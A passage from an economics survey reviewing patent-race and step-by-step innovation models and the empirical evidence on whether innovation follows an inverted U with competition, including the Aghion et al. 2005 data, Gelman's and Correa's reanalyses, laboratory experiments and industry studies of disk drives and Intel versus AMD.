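A third model by Fudenberg and colleagues shows how far behind a firm can fall before it gives up. Each firm must complete a fixed number of steps to win the patent. In each period it can take no steps, one or two, and it sees its rival's choice only after the period ends. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

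This example uses their rules with invented figures. The patent is worth $100 million. Taking one step costs $6 million and taking two at once costs $20 million, so a firm with no rival would always take one step at a time. The table shows what each firm does when the leader has two steps left.

| Steps left (leader, laggard) | What the leader does | What the laggard does | Expected profit, leader | Expected profit, laggard |
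|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (tied) | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 30 | 30 |
| 2 and 3 | Takes one step with probability 2/3, otherwise two | Quits with probability 7/8, otherwise takes two steps | 80 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | Takes one step at a time | Quits | 88 | 0 |

When the firms are tied, they spend $40 million between them to get a patent that one firm could have obtained for $12 million.

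A laggard that is one step behind has a harder choice. If it always quit, the leader would slow down, and the laggard could then gain by spending 20 to reach a tie worth 30. If it always chased, the leader would hurry and the laggard's 20 would be wasted. Both firms therefore randomize. The leader goes slowly two-thirds of the time, so the laggard's expected payoff from chasing, before costs, equals the 20 it spends.

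A firm two steps behind can at best cut the gap to one step, by hurrying while the leader goes slowly. Being one step behind has an expected profit of zero, so paying $20 million to get there makes no sense. A bigger prize makes tied firms race over a longer stretch and makes a firm one step behind willing to chase from further out, but the expected profit from being one step behind is still zero.

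The chance to overtake the leader can change whether a laggard should quit. Suppose the leader has three steps left and the laggard five, and the laggard can pay $20 million for a chance at a breakthrough while the leader takes one step. If the breakthrough only brings the laggard level, both firms have two steps left and the laggard's position is worth $30 million, so it should try only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. If the breakthrough puts it one step ahead, its position is worth $80 million, and any chance above one-quarter is enough. At even odds, the laggard should therefore continue only if the breakthrough would put it ahead. This calculation assumes that the leader keeps its slow pace. A leader that expected to be overtaken would probably hurry more often, which would raise the chance of success the laggard needs.

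The outcome in the model also depends on how quickly firms learn about each other's progress. If the reporting period is half as long, and each firm can do half as much in it for half the cost, the laggard chases only when it is at most half a step behind. As the reporting delay shrinks to zero, only tied firms compete. A laggard can catch up only because the leader does not learn of its progress in time to respond, so secrecy about progress helps keep laggards in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues caution that a laggard's expected profit could be above zero if discovery is uncertain enough and the delay is long enough.

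### Effort during the race

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players, each some distance from a finishing line, who compete for a single prize that goes to the first to cross it. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival, and that when competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage. A player is more likely to win if it values the prize more, is more patient, makes progress more efficiently or starts closer to the line. Harris and Vickers concluded that a firm in a patent race, such as an established monopolist, may have little to fear from a potential competitor.

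Their later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), makes progress partly random. Its main model resembles a tug-of-war, in which a single number measures who is ahead and by how much. The leader works harder than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap narrows. The same results hold under certain conditions in a second model, in which each competitor has its own distance to cover. Grossman and Shapiro reached similar conclusions in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), which models a two-stage patent race. The leader does more research than the laggard, and both do more if the laggard catches up.

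In these races, only one firm wins the prize, so extra effort is worth most when it is likely to change who wins. When the gap is wide, the leader can win without hurrying and the laggard is unlikely to win even if it works hard. Once a gap opens, it tends to widen because the leader works harder than the laggard. As in the 2005 model, tied firms work hardest. But the leader also does research, which it doesn't do in the 2005 model because of the one-step cap.

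*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that keep innovating in a race with no end. A firm's lead is how many more innovations it has made than its rival. Hörner found that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to make its lead durable. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to stop its rival's lead from becoming durable. A laggard that quits a race for one patent saves its research costs and loses only a small chance of the prize, whereas in Hörner's race, stopping may let a temporary disadvantage become a durable one.

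### Wide gaps in growth models

The growth model that Aghion and colleagues published in 2001 also has no finishing line. Its state is the technology gap between leader and laggard, n, which has no upper limit. As in the 2005 model, a firm's pace of innovation depends on the value it would gain from a success. A success by the leader widens the gap from n to n + 1, while a single success by the laggard closes the whole gap, whether it is one step or twenty.

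Under this assumption, when each innovation changes costs only slightly and the two firms' products are not perfect substitutes, a laggard loses about the same amount of value with each step it falls behind. One success recovers all of that value, so a laggard five steps behind has about five times as much to gain as a laggard one step behind, and it works about five times as hard. Leaders work at about the same pace as tied firms, whatever the size of their lead.

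When the products are perfect substitutes, a lagging firm does almost no research, however far behind it is. It earns nothing while behind, and catching up is worth almost nothing because tied firms compete away their profits. Leaders and tied firms still do research, all at about the same pace. The Nobel committee's background paper describes firms far behind in this model as discouraged, but when innovations are small, this is true only if the products are perfect substitutes.

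The inverted U also disappears when innovations are small. Competition still makes ties rarer, but it speeds up research enough to outweigh this, so growth keeps rising as competition increases. Aghion and colleagues used the one-step model to approximate the opposite case, where innovations are so large that one step gives a leader almost all the profit it could ever earn.

Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, asked whether a leader's patent protection should depend on the size of its lead. The state variable is again the technology gap. Patents expire at random, and when one does, the laggard copies the leader and draws level. The expiry rate can depend on the gap, so a government could protect large leads more strongly than small ones. In the main version, a single success by the laggard also closes the whole gap.

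Acemoglu and Akcigit observe that in racing models generally, a wide gap discourages research by both firms. In their main version, it directly discourages only the leader, because each further step adds less to its profit. In the earlier example with γ = 2, a third step would add half as much as the second. The laggard earns nothing however far behind it is, and a single success always brings it level. If patents expire at the same rate at every gap, it therefore puts in the same effort whether it is one step behind or ten.

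Acemoglu and Akcigit found that the best policy protects leaders more strongly the further ahead they are, because a large, well-protected lead also motivates firms that have not reached it yet. They call this the trickle-down effect. Aghion and colleagues had conjectured the opposite in 2001, that weaker protection for firms with large leads would help by bringing laggards back into contention. In Acemoglu and Akcigit's calculations, the best policy raises growth from 1.86 to 2.04 percent a year with fewer people working in research. If the faster rate lasted for fifty years, output would end up about 9 percent higher. Weakening protection equally for everyone reduces both growth and welfare. The argument for protecting large leads also holds when laggards close the gap one step at a time.

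They illustrate the effect with a smaller model in which the gap is at most two steps and research costs rise in proportion to pace. A leader one step ahead works at this pace:

x₁ = (π₋₁ − π₋₂)/φ − r + η₁ − 2η₂

Here π₋₁ and π₋₂ are the profits of a firm one and two steps behind, φ is the cost of a unit of pace, and r is the interest rate. Patents expire at rate η₁ when the lead is one step and η₂ when it is two. A higher η₁ makes a leader who is one step ahead work harder because its current lead is less secure, while a higher η₂ makes it work less because a two-step lead is worth less.

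In this smaller model, a laggard works harder the further behind it is, the opposite of discouragement, because research costs are proportional to pace. With such costs, a firm chooses a moderate pace only if one more unit of research is worth exactly what it costs, so in equilibrium each firm's pace must leave its rival indifferent between doing slightly more research and slightly less. The firm two steps behind has to work hard because that holds down the value of the leader's large lead. In the full model, each increase in pace costs more than the last, so this reasoning does not carry over.

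Acemoglu and Akcigit introduce their question with the US antitrust case against Microsoft, which began in 1998. Microsoft's research spending had been rising relative to its sector's average, but it began to fall relative to that average after the case began. Other leading firms' relative spending also fell, although they had partly benefited from the restrictions on Microsoft. This would fit a trickle-down effect, but Acemoglu and Akcigit note that unrelated factors could explain it.

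### Interest rates and the spread of knowledge

*Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2022) models two firms, with the laggard closing the gap one step at a time. Each firm decides whether to invest based on the number of steps between them. Both invest when the gap is small. As it widens, the laggard stops first and the leader continues for a while. A laggard far behind would have to pay for many steps before it earned much, and it would have to pass through a tie, where competition is toughest. The leader keeps investing because it needs only a few more steps to put itself out of reach.

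Lower interest rates make distant profits worth more today, so in this model both firms invest over a wider range of gaps when the rate falls. The leader's range grows by more, because a lasting lead is worth more to a firm that discounts the future less, and the laggard knows that its rival will try harder to keep that lead. As the interest rate approaches zero, industries spend almost all their time with wide gaps, and growth falls towards what the free spread of knowledge alone can support. Liu, Mian and Sufi also found that when US interest rates fall, the share prices of industry leaders rise by more than those of other firms in the industry, particularly when rates are already low. This supports the claim that leaders benefit more from low rates, but it does not directly show that laggards cut their research.

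Akcigit and Ates, in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), used a related model to explain why American industries have become more concentrated and fewer new firms have been starting up. The state is again the gap between leader and laggard, and laggards sometimes draw level because knowledge spreads from the leader. Slower diffusion of knowledge, like a lower imitation rate h in the 2005 model, leaves fewer industries tied. It also reduces the threat that leaders will be caught. Akcigit and Ates compared this explanation with others, including lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher entry costs, and found that slower diffusion accounted for most of the changes. Nobody observes the rate of diffusion directly, so the estimate depends on the structure of their model.

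Whether a laggard continues depends on how much of the gap one success can close and how much it saves by stopping. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance their technology. Each firm's profits rise continuously with its own capability, and development has no direct cost, so stopping saves nothing. In the paper's "pacing" equilibrium, a firm that is behind always advances at full speed until it catches up, and only the leader, or two tied firms, may pause. A firm with a large research bill would save a great deal by quitting, which would make this reason to continue much weaker.

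## Whether industry data show the inverted U

The models allow innovation to rise with competition, to fall, or to rise and then fall, so only data can settle which pattern real industries follow. For a long time economists mostly fitted straight lines. According to Aghion and colleagues, early studies inspired by Schumpeter compared industries at a single date and typically found less innovation where competition was stronger. In the 1990s Nickell, and later Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen, found more. Scherer was an exception. In 1967 he fitted a curve to data on the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell. But he too compared companies at one date, so lasting differences between industries could have produced his result.

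### British patents from 1973 to 1994

Aghion and colleagues (2005) followed 17 broad industries over 22 years, using data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. The sample includes every firm whose name begins with a letter from A to L and every firm with a large research budget, except those with missing data or a large merger. They counted each firm's patents at the US patent office, where firms from many countries file, and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited more often. They averaged these counts by industry and year, which gave 354 observations. The average is 6.65, higher than the median of 3.35, because a few industries patent far more than the rest.

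Competition, measured as one minus the industry's average profit margin, averages 0.95 and ranges from 0.87 (office and computing machinery in 1973) to 0.99 (motor vehicles in 1982).

Their main equation is:

expected patents = exp(β₁c + β₂c² + industry effect + year effect)

Here c is measured competition. The industry effect allows each industry its own normal level of patenting, and the year effect accounts for economy-wide shocks. The estimates of β₁ and β₂ therefore depend on how an industry's patents change when its own margins change. β₁ is estimated at 387.46 and β₂ at −204.55, each more than five standard errors from zero. Because β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, the curve rises and then falls, with its peak at −β₁/(2β₂), or 0.947. The median c is 0.95, so the sample has many observations on both sides of the peak.

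The curve is fairly flat around the peak. Expected patents are about 10 percent below their maximum when measured competition is one standard deviation (0.023) above or below the peak. But they are about 70 percent below the maximum at the lowest level of competition in the sample, and about 31 percent below it at the highest.

Aghion and colleagues checked the inverted U in several ways. A curve that did not have to be a parabola also rose and then fell. So did a curve fitted to five-year averages, which allow for a delay between a change in competition and its effect on patents, although averaging left only 67 observations. They also reported that each of the four most innovative industries showed all or part of an inverted U. When they replaced patents with research spending, the estimates had the same signs but were not statistically significant. That sample was much smaller because British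 firms did not have to report research spending before 1990.

Innovation can also change competition. A successful innovator may earn a higher margin or drive out its rivals, which would make competition look worse for innovation than it is. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked for changes in competition that had other causes. They used the privatisation of industries such as steel and telecoms; the EU Single Market Programme of 1988, which lowered trade barriers more in some industries than in others; and rulings by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission in industries such as brewing and razor blades. They also used figures for the same industries in the United States and France, including imports and productivity. Such variables, called instruments, are valid only if they affect patents only through competition. Using them barely changed the estimates, and the peak moved from 0.947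 to 0.940.

### The tests on the technology gap

An inverted U does not by itself confirm the step-by-step model, because other theories predict the same shape. *Reconciling the Original Schumpeterian Model with the Observed Inverted-U Relationship* (2018) attributes the curve to limits on credit. When competition is low and innovation very profitable, untalented innovators imitate talented ones, so lenders limit credit for everyone. Tougher competition makes imitation less attractive, which lets talented innovators borrow more. This theory does not require tied firms or laggards, so predictions about the technology gap test the step-by-step model more specifically than the inverted U does.

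One of those predictions is that competition widens an industry's average productivity gap. Aghion and colleagues tested it by regressing the gap on competition. The coefficient was 2.858 (standard error 0.400) with year effects only, and fell to 0.942 (standard error 0.419) once they added industry effects. The sign is as predicted, but the effect is small. Within an industry, a one-standard-deviation rise in competition goes with a gap about 0.02 wider, compared with a standard deviation of 0.155 for the gap itself.

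The link could also arise because a bad year for weak firms both lowers the industry's average margin and widens the productivity gap, even if no rival has become more aggressive. In the model, a wider gap raises the average margin, which would work against the finding, but the model's laggard earns zero, whereas real laggards can lose money.

The other prediction is that the inverted U is higher and steeper where firms are closer together. Aghion and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the industries with below-median gaps. It was higher at every level of competition, and they described it as steeper. But the average gap in the whole sample is 0.49, meaning the average firm was about half as productive as the best one, so many of these "close" industries were probably far from tied in the model's sense.

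The estimates behind this comparison are weaker than the graph suggests. Two extra terms let the curve vary with closeness. They are jointly significant at the 2 percent level, but neither is significant alone. It is also unclear what they measure, because the published table labels the variable as the gap itself, whereas the text describes a group of industries with small gaps. If the variable marks small gaps, the estimated peak is about 18 percent higher in close industries, as the model predicts, but it falls at a competition level of 0.944 instead of 0.952, whereas the model predicts a higher level. If the variable is the gap itself, the position of the peak fits the model but its height does not. Either way, the curvature changes by less than 2 percent. This test offers little support for the claim that closeness strengthens the response to competition.

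### Whether innovation really falls after the peak

Fitting a parabola to the data may have helped to produce the inverted U. A parabola that bends downward has to fall eventually, even if the true relationship only levels off. For example, a reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog pointed out that the logarithm of x keeps rising as x grows, but a parabola fitted to it for x from 1 to 100 peaks at about 82 and then declines.

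In a 2014 post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn proposed a better test and applied it to the 2005 data. They fitted one straight line to the observations below the estimated peak and another to those above it. If the inverted U is real, the second line should slope downward. It did, with a slope 3.75 standard errors below zero.

Gelman raised the same concern after Aghion and Howitt won the Nobel prize. In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), he noted that the points on the original graph seemed to flatten out rather than fall. At the highest levels of competition, the published curve gave about 2.5 patents, while the nearby points averaged about 8. He suspected that the curve's shape came only from the choice to fit a parabola.

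He then downloaded the data and, in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), largely withdrew that suspicion. The original graph showed raw patent counts with a curve that had been adjusted for differences between industries, so the two did not match. The inverted U depends on that adjustment. If it is left out, and the large variation in the patent counts is corrected for, the standard error of the squared term is larger than the estimate itself. With the adjustment, the squared term is between two and four standard errors from zero, depending on the statistical method.

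Gelman also replaced the parabola with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, a shape that can rise and fall, rise and level off, or keep rising. The right-hand line sloped downward in all 4,000 simulated draws from the fitted model. Its slope was very uncertain, with a 90 percent range from about −11 to −150. He had to set the sharpness of the bend by hand, and the computation did not run reliably with some other settings.

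In December 2025 he submitted a short version, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, to the *Journal of Robustness Reports*. He used the square root of the patent count and put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at more than 99 percent. His main reservation is that he, like Aghion and colleagues, assumed the same curve for all 17 industries. Each industry has at most 22 observations, too few to estimate its own curve reliably. He thinks that fitting the industries separately would not produce the U. Aghion and colleagues, however, reported that the four most innovative industries showed all or part of an inverted U, although "part" of one could be a line that only rises or only falls.

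These reanalyses support the claim that, in this dataset, patents rise and then fall with measured competition when one curve is fitted to all industries. Gelman still rejects the idea that the paper provides strong evidence about competition and innovation, because he doubts that patent counts measure innovation well or that profit margins measure competition well.

### Instruments and the break in the early 1980s

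Correa (2011), in *Innovation & Competition in a Memory Process*, used the same data to question the original study's instruments and choice of years. Correa counted 36 instruments and tested whether they were valid. Valid instruments would affect patents only through competition, so they should explain none of the variation in patents that the main equation leaves unexplained, but these explained a significant part of it. Privatisation is an obvious candidate for an invalid instrument, because governments privatise firms partly to cut their costs, which may change how much the firms innovate even if competition stays the same.

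Correa then re-estimated the curve using nine instruments that passed the test. He also split the sample at 1983. The table gives the peak implied by each set of estimates. Measured competition in the sample ranges from 0.87 to 0.99, so a peak near 0.87 means that patents fall as competition increases over almost the whole range, and a peak above 0.99 means that they rise throughout.

| Years | Instruments | Competition at the peak | Competition terms jointly significant |
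|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1994 | Original set | 0.941 | Yes |
| 1973–1994 | Nine that passed | 0.880 | Yes |
| 1973–1982 | Original set | 0.997 | Yes |
| 1983–1994 | Original set | 0.932 | No |
| 1973–1982 | Nine that passed | 0.941 | No |
| 1983–1994 | Nine that passed | 0.871 | No |

With the nine instruments, the inverted U becomes a decline, as in the older Schumpeterian models. But Correa picked the instruments with the weakest links to the unexplained variation in patents, which weakens this result because it made them likely to pass the test. They also predict competition poorly. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 3.49 for the nine and 4.81 for the full set, and economists often want at least 10. Correa warned readers to treat the results carefully for this reason.

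Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, reported that competition and innovation were positively related from 1973 to 1982 and unrelated from 1983 to 1994. The paper splits the data at 1983 because in October 1982 the United States gave all patent appeals, which regional courts had heard before, to a single new court. Correa cites Jaffe and Lerner, who argued that patents then became easier to obtain and declined in quality. The British firms' patents in the dataset were all American, so the change could have altered the counts without any change in innovation.

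The lack of a significant relationship after 1983 does not show that none existed, because each half of the sample has fewer than 200 observations. The date of the break is also uncertain. In his thesis, Correa estimated it from the data and got 1981 with the original instruments, but he found no break with the nine instruments. When he divided the years into shorter periods, he found a significant relationship only in 1973 to 1976, and it was an inverted U. The curve in the full sample is therefore better established than the pattern in any part of it. A government could not use these data to tell whether an industry in 1990 was above or below the peak.

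### American industries

Since patenting patterns may differ between countries, several economists repeated the test with American data. Hashmi (2013) studied manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges, using the same kind of patent measure and taking low markups as a sign of strong competition. His instrument for competition was an average of exchange rates weighted by each industry's trade. When the dollar rises, imports become cheaper and American producers face more competition for reasons unrelated to their own research. He found a mildly negative relationship between competition and patenting, which held up under many alternative assumptions. But a strong dollar also makes American exports harder to sell, so it may reduce research by shrinking the market as well as by increasing competition.

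Hashmi attributed the difference from Britain to wider technology gaps between firms in American industries. He modified the 2005 model to produce both results, and found support in the data for his assumption that British industries were more neck-and-neck. This agrees with the original model, in which innovation only falls with competition when laggards copy slowly and ties are rare. He also acknowledged that differences in data and samples might explain the different results.

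Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, examined American manufacturing industries over more than two decades and found the opposite. More competitive industries had faster technological progress, whether measured by patents or by productivity growth. Hashmi's explanation cannot resolve this disagreement, because both studies cover American manufacturing. Differences in samples, years and methods must account for at least part of it.

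An earlier version of the work with Ornaghi, in Correa's thesis, points to another possible cause. The 2005 model assumes that a firm's past successes do not affect its chance of innovating now. Correa assumed instead that a firm that has just innovated is more likely to do so again. In this model, a laggard that draws level has a good chance of soon taking the lead, so it keeps trying even when competition is fierce. Industries spend most of their time tied, and innovation rises with competition at every level of competition. In a sample of 220 American industries from 1991 to 2003, Correa and Ornaghi found that innovation rose with competition where past success seemed to matter. In the other industries, innovation declined once competition was already high. Correa tried to split the British data the same way, but the results were less informative because only five industries were in the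 group where past success mattered.

### Foreign entry and import competition

Several studies look at events that exposed firms to new rivals rather than at the average margin. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) studied foreign firms setting up new operations in Britain. After they entered, existing firms patented more and raised their productivity faster in industries near the technological frontier, but not in industries far behind it. To test whether entry caused these gains, the study used British and European policy reforms that had made entry easier. Its explanation is that a firm near the frontier can hold off a newcomer by innovating, while a firm far behind is likely to lose the market whatever it does.

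The growth of Chinese exports was a larger shock. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen followed firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007 and found that those most exposed to Chinese imports increased their patenting, use of information technology and productivity. As a source of variation outside the firms' control, they used the removal of import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Campbell and Mau later reported in a published comment that the patent result was not robust.

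*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite in the United States, where firms exposed to Chinese imports lost sales and profits, cut research spending and produced fewer patents. The fall was larger among firms that were less profitable to begin with.

French data show a similar split. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) studied firms whose export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Patenting rose a few years later, but only among firms that were already more productive. The suggested reason is that bigger markets reward innovation but also attract competitors, which discourages weaker firms. *Opposing Firm-Level Responses to the China Shock* (2021), by several of the same economists, found that competition from Chinese goods reduced sales, jobs and innovation, mostly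 at firms with low productivity.

Closeness to the frontier explains why firms or industries within each study responded differently better than it explains why the studies' results differ. Stronger firms generally respond better to new competition than weaker ones. But American manufacturers were not obviously further from the frontier than European ones, so closeness does not explain why Chinese imports would raise patenting in Europe and lower it in the United States. If Campbell and Mau are right about the European patents, the results may conflict less than they seem to.

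The shocks also differ from tougher competition in the step-by-step model, where the size of the market stays fixed. Chinese imports took sales away from Western firms, and a firm with a smaller market earns less from any innovation, so it could cut its research for that reason alone. "Close to the frontier" also has a different meaning here, describing how advanced a firm or industry is compared with the best. Two firms can both be near the frontier without being each other's main rivals.

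### Patents and margins as measures

Patents measure innovation imperfectly because firms keep some inventions secret and file some patents mainly to block competitors. Counting citations helps to separate important patents from trivial ones, but it does not correct for shifts over time in how readily firms file patents or offices grant them. These shifts matter a great deal when the estimates depend on changes within each industry. Gelman considers this the main weakness of the 2005 study.

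Gelman was also puzzled by some of the patterns, such as very high patenting in furniture. The cause is probably his industry names, which he took from a general list of two-digit codes that he found online. The names match the American classification, and they don't include motor vehicles or office machinery, both of which the 2005 paper mentions among its industries. In the British classification of 1980, code 25, which he labelled furniture, is the chemical industry, where heavy patenting is expected. The mistake does not affect his fitted curves, because the calculations use only the codes.

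The alternatives to patents as measures of innovation also have problems. Research spending measures inputs rather than results. Productivity covers innovations that firms never patent, but Correa points out that common methods of estimating it can be biased when firms have power over prices, which is when a study of competition most needs accurate estimates.

Margins are an indirect measure of competition. An industry's average margin may fall because its firms are competing harder, because demand has dropped, or because costs have risen. Aghion and colleagues assumed the same 8.5 percent cost of capital for every firm in every year, which ignores differences in risk and changes in interest rates, though they reported that the inverted U remained when they left this cost out. Small errors also matter, because the average margin is only 5 percent and a mistake of two percentage points is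 almost as large as the standard deviation of measured competition.

Finally, the industries are defined so broadly that closeness between rivals is hard to measure. The chemical industry, for example, includes firms that make paint and firms that make medicines. The 2005 data measure each firm's technology gap from the most productive firm in the whole industry, even if the two never compete. An industry could contain several pairs of evenly matched rivals and still have a wide average gap.

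## What experiments and single-industry studies show about closeness

Broad industry averages don't show which firms are level with their actual rivals. In a laboratory, researchers know exactly how far apart two players are and can increase competition while holding everything else constant. Economists who study a single industry have less control, but they can compare specific rivals directly.

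### An experiment built on the step-by-step model

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, turned the step-by-step model into two laboratory experiments. Players acted as firms and paid for research, and each success moved a player's technology up one step. The experimenters set the intensity of competition by choosing how much profit players earned while tied, which is what Δ determines in the 2005 model.

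Tougher competition significantly increased research investment by tied players. It reduced investment by laggards, particularly when the time horizon was short. It also left a smaller share of pairs tied, as the 2005 model predicts.

The 2005 model helps explain why the time horizon matters. A chance that the game will soon end works like a high discount rate, because both make later profits count for less. In the earlier example, with γ = 2 and h = 0.3, moving from full collusion to a price war cuts the laggard's pace by 40 percent if the discount rate is 5 percent a year. At a rate of 100 percent, which corresponds to a game that lasts one year on average, the laggard's pace falls by 79 percent, from 0.170 to 0.035. A laggard needs two successes to earn a leader's profit, and a short game rarely leaves time for both. A tied firm needs only one, so its pace still rises, from 0.180 to 0.340.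 These figures come from the model, but the experiment found effects in the same direction.

This is the most direct test of both effects, because the experimenters controlled the one factor that should matter in theory. But they also wrote the model's assumptions into the rules. Players could not lose customers, run out of money or misjudge how far ahead a rival was. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to these incentives roughly as the theory predicts, but not how often real markets create them. For example, a real laggard may keep some customers of its own, and tougher competition can then make it innovate faster.

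### Patent races in the laboratory

Other experiments test how effort depends on the gap between competitors. David Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) reports an experiment based on the 1987 race model of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader works harder than the laggard and effort rises as the gap narrows.

Zizzo found "only limited support" for the theory. Tied players invested more as they neared the end of the race, but the tie itself may have had little to do with it, because players generally invested more as they made progress, for reasons Zizzo could not explain. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as the theory predicts. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened.

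Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to the theory. They randomly and anonymously paired players in races with no fixed end date, and varied who started ahead and how far the players were from the target. On average, tied players put in the most effort, leaders less, and followers the least. Players who started behind were less likely to win. Knowledge that spilled over from one player to the other in the previous round increased investment.

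In both experiments, a distant follower tends to do less than a leader, but the results differ for a follower that is only slightly behind. Neither result tests the discouragement effect, because a laggard could work less than its rival at every level of competition without changing its effort when competition changes.

### Disk drive makers that trailed the leader

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) looked for racing behaviour among disk drive makers, using data on their actual decisions to innovate. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more. This matches Jennifer Reinganum's theoretical work, in which an established leader has less to gain from an innovation that replaces its own product.

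Trailing firms might innovate more for reasons unrelated to rivalry, so Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, financing constraints and the turnover of firms. The pattern was also weaker where Lerner expected rivalry to matter less, among firms that made drives for their own use and in periods with many entrants, which strengthens the case that firms were responding to each other.

Lerner's result conflicts with the racing models in which the leader works hardest. It fits the 2005 model better, because in that model the laggard does research and the leader does none, although the leader is idle only because its lead cannot exceed one step. Like the patent-race experiments, Lerner's study compares firms in different positions. It does not compare firms in the same position under mild and tough competition, so it neither confirms nor refutes the discouragement effect. It does count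 against the broader idea that firms give up once they fall behind.

Two later works suggest why a leader might do less. Igami estimated a model of hard disk makers from 1981 to 1998 to explain why established firms adopted new technology later than entrants. The established firms had a large cost advantage and strong reasons to move before their rivals, but they were reluctant because new products would take sales from their old ones. This loss, which economists call cannibalization, explained at least 51 percent of the delay.

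Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, offers another possible reason. Many earlier race models assume that only a firm's current research affects its chance of success. Doraszelski let firms build up knowledge and found that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works harder to catch up. The leader can rely partly on what it already knows, while its rival has to make up the difference with new research.

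### Intel with and without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied processors for personal computers, where Intel and AMD together made about 95 percent of sales. Their quarterly data cover 1993 to 2004 and include prices, production costs, market shares and research spending. They measured innovation by the speed of each firm's chips on standard tests, which avoided the problems of patent counts. Intel led for most of the period, but AMD narrowed the gap in 1997 and caught up in mid-2000.

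Nobody has observed this market without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon simulated it. They built a model in which each firm chooses its prices and research spending, and buyers decide when to replace their computers. They chose the model's parameters so that its results matched the real averages for prices, market shares and innovation. Then they changed the market's structure and ran 10,000 simulated histories for each version. The table gives the main results, with a step meaning an improvement of roughly 20 percent in quality.

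| Simulated market | Chance per quarter that the best chip improves by one step | Industry research spending per quarter ($ million) | Average price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD as estimated | 0.599 | 830 | 194 |
| Intel against an equally capable copy of itself | 0.501 | 652 | 147 |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | 1,672 | 297 |
| Two equal firms that cannot learn from each other | 0.438 | 486 | 158 |

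Goettler and Gordon estimate that innovation would have been 4.2 percent faster if Intel had had no rival. Processors do not wear out, and a survey they cite put replacements at 82 percent of computer purchases in 2004, so Intel had to improve its chips to persuade existing owners to buy again. A monopolist can charge much more for each improvement, which pays for more research. Consumers would still have been worse off without AMD, by about $12 billion a year, because higher prices would have outweighed the faster progress.

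The second row is more relevant to closeness. Replacing AMD with a firm as capable as Intel reduces innovation by 16 percent, because two equal firms compete so hard on price that research is less profitable. The escape-competition effect can still hold even if fierce price competition between equals leaves an industry with less research than a monopoly.

The size and even the direction of the Intel result depend on the market. When first-time buyers arrive faster, a monopolist has less need to tempt existing owners to upgrade, so two competing firms innovate more than one. Competition also speeds up innovation when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, but the preferences estimated for microprocessor buyers were far from that.

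Learning from rivals also affects how much firms innovate. Intel and AMD license many of their technologies to each other, and in the model a laggard's research succeeds more easily because of what the leader has already done. With this advantage at its estimated strength, two equal firms are usually tied or one step apart and take turns in the lead. Without it, they compete hard at first, until one falls behind. A laggard seven steps behind stops research altogether, and the leader, no longer under threat, also slows down. Innovation is fastest between these extremes. When the advantage is 40 percent of its estimated strength, two equal firms innovate 11 percent more than a monopolist. Losing the lead then hurts a firm more than it would at the estimated strength, so both have good reason to compete for it, but the laggard keeps doing research.

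Goettler and Gordon then tested the 2005 model's predictions by making competition tougher, letting buyers switch more easily between the two firms' products. For a product that buyers purchase again each quarter, tied firms did more research, laggards did less and ties became rarer, all as Aghion and colleagues predicted. But the inverted U did not appear, because the leader also did more research as competition increased. For a durable product, both tied firms and laggards did more research, so the escape-competition effect appeared in both versions but the discouragement effect appeared only in the first.

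A different simulation did produce an inverted U. Intel had been accused of rewarding computer makers for using only its chips. When Goettler and Gordon simulated shutting AMD out of a growing share of the market, innovation rose until AMD had lost access to half the market, then fell slightly. At the peak, innovation was 4.8 percent faster than in the estimated market. The simulation varied AMD's access to customers rather than the profit of evenly matched firms, so the result does not confirm the 2005 explanation of the curve.

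### From a dozen hard disk makers to three

The hard disk industry shrank from about a dozen global manufacturers to three in 20 years, mostly through mergers. Igami and Uetake (2020) used this history in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* to study how innovation depends on the number of rivals.

They had data on prices, total shipments, each firm's market share, and every merger, entry and exit. They inferred innovation from changes in firms' costs, which they estimated from market shares. This relied on the assumption that firms compete by choosing how much to produce, so that a firm with a larger share must have lower costs. They counted a fall in a firm's estimated cost as an innovation unless a merger explained it. From firms' decisions to innovate, merge or enter, they estimated what each of these costs, and then worked out how often a firm would innovate with different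 numbers of rivals.

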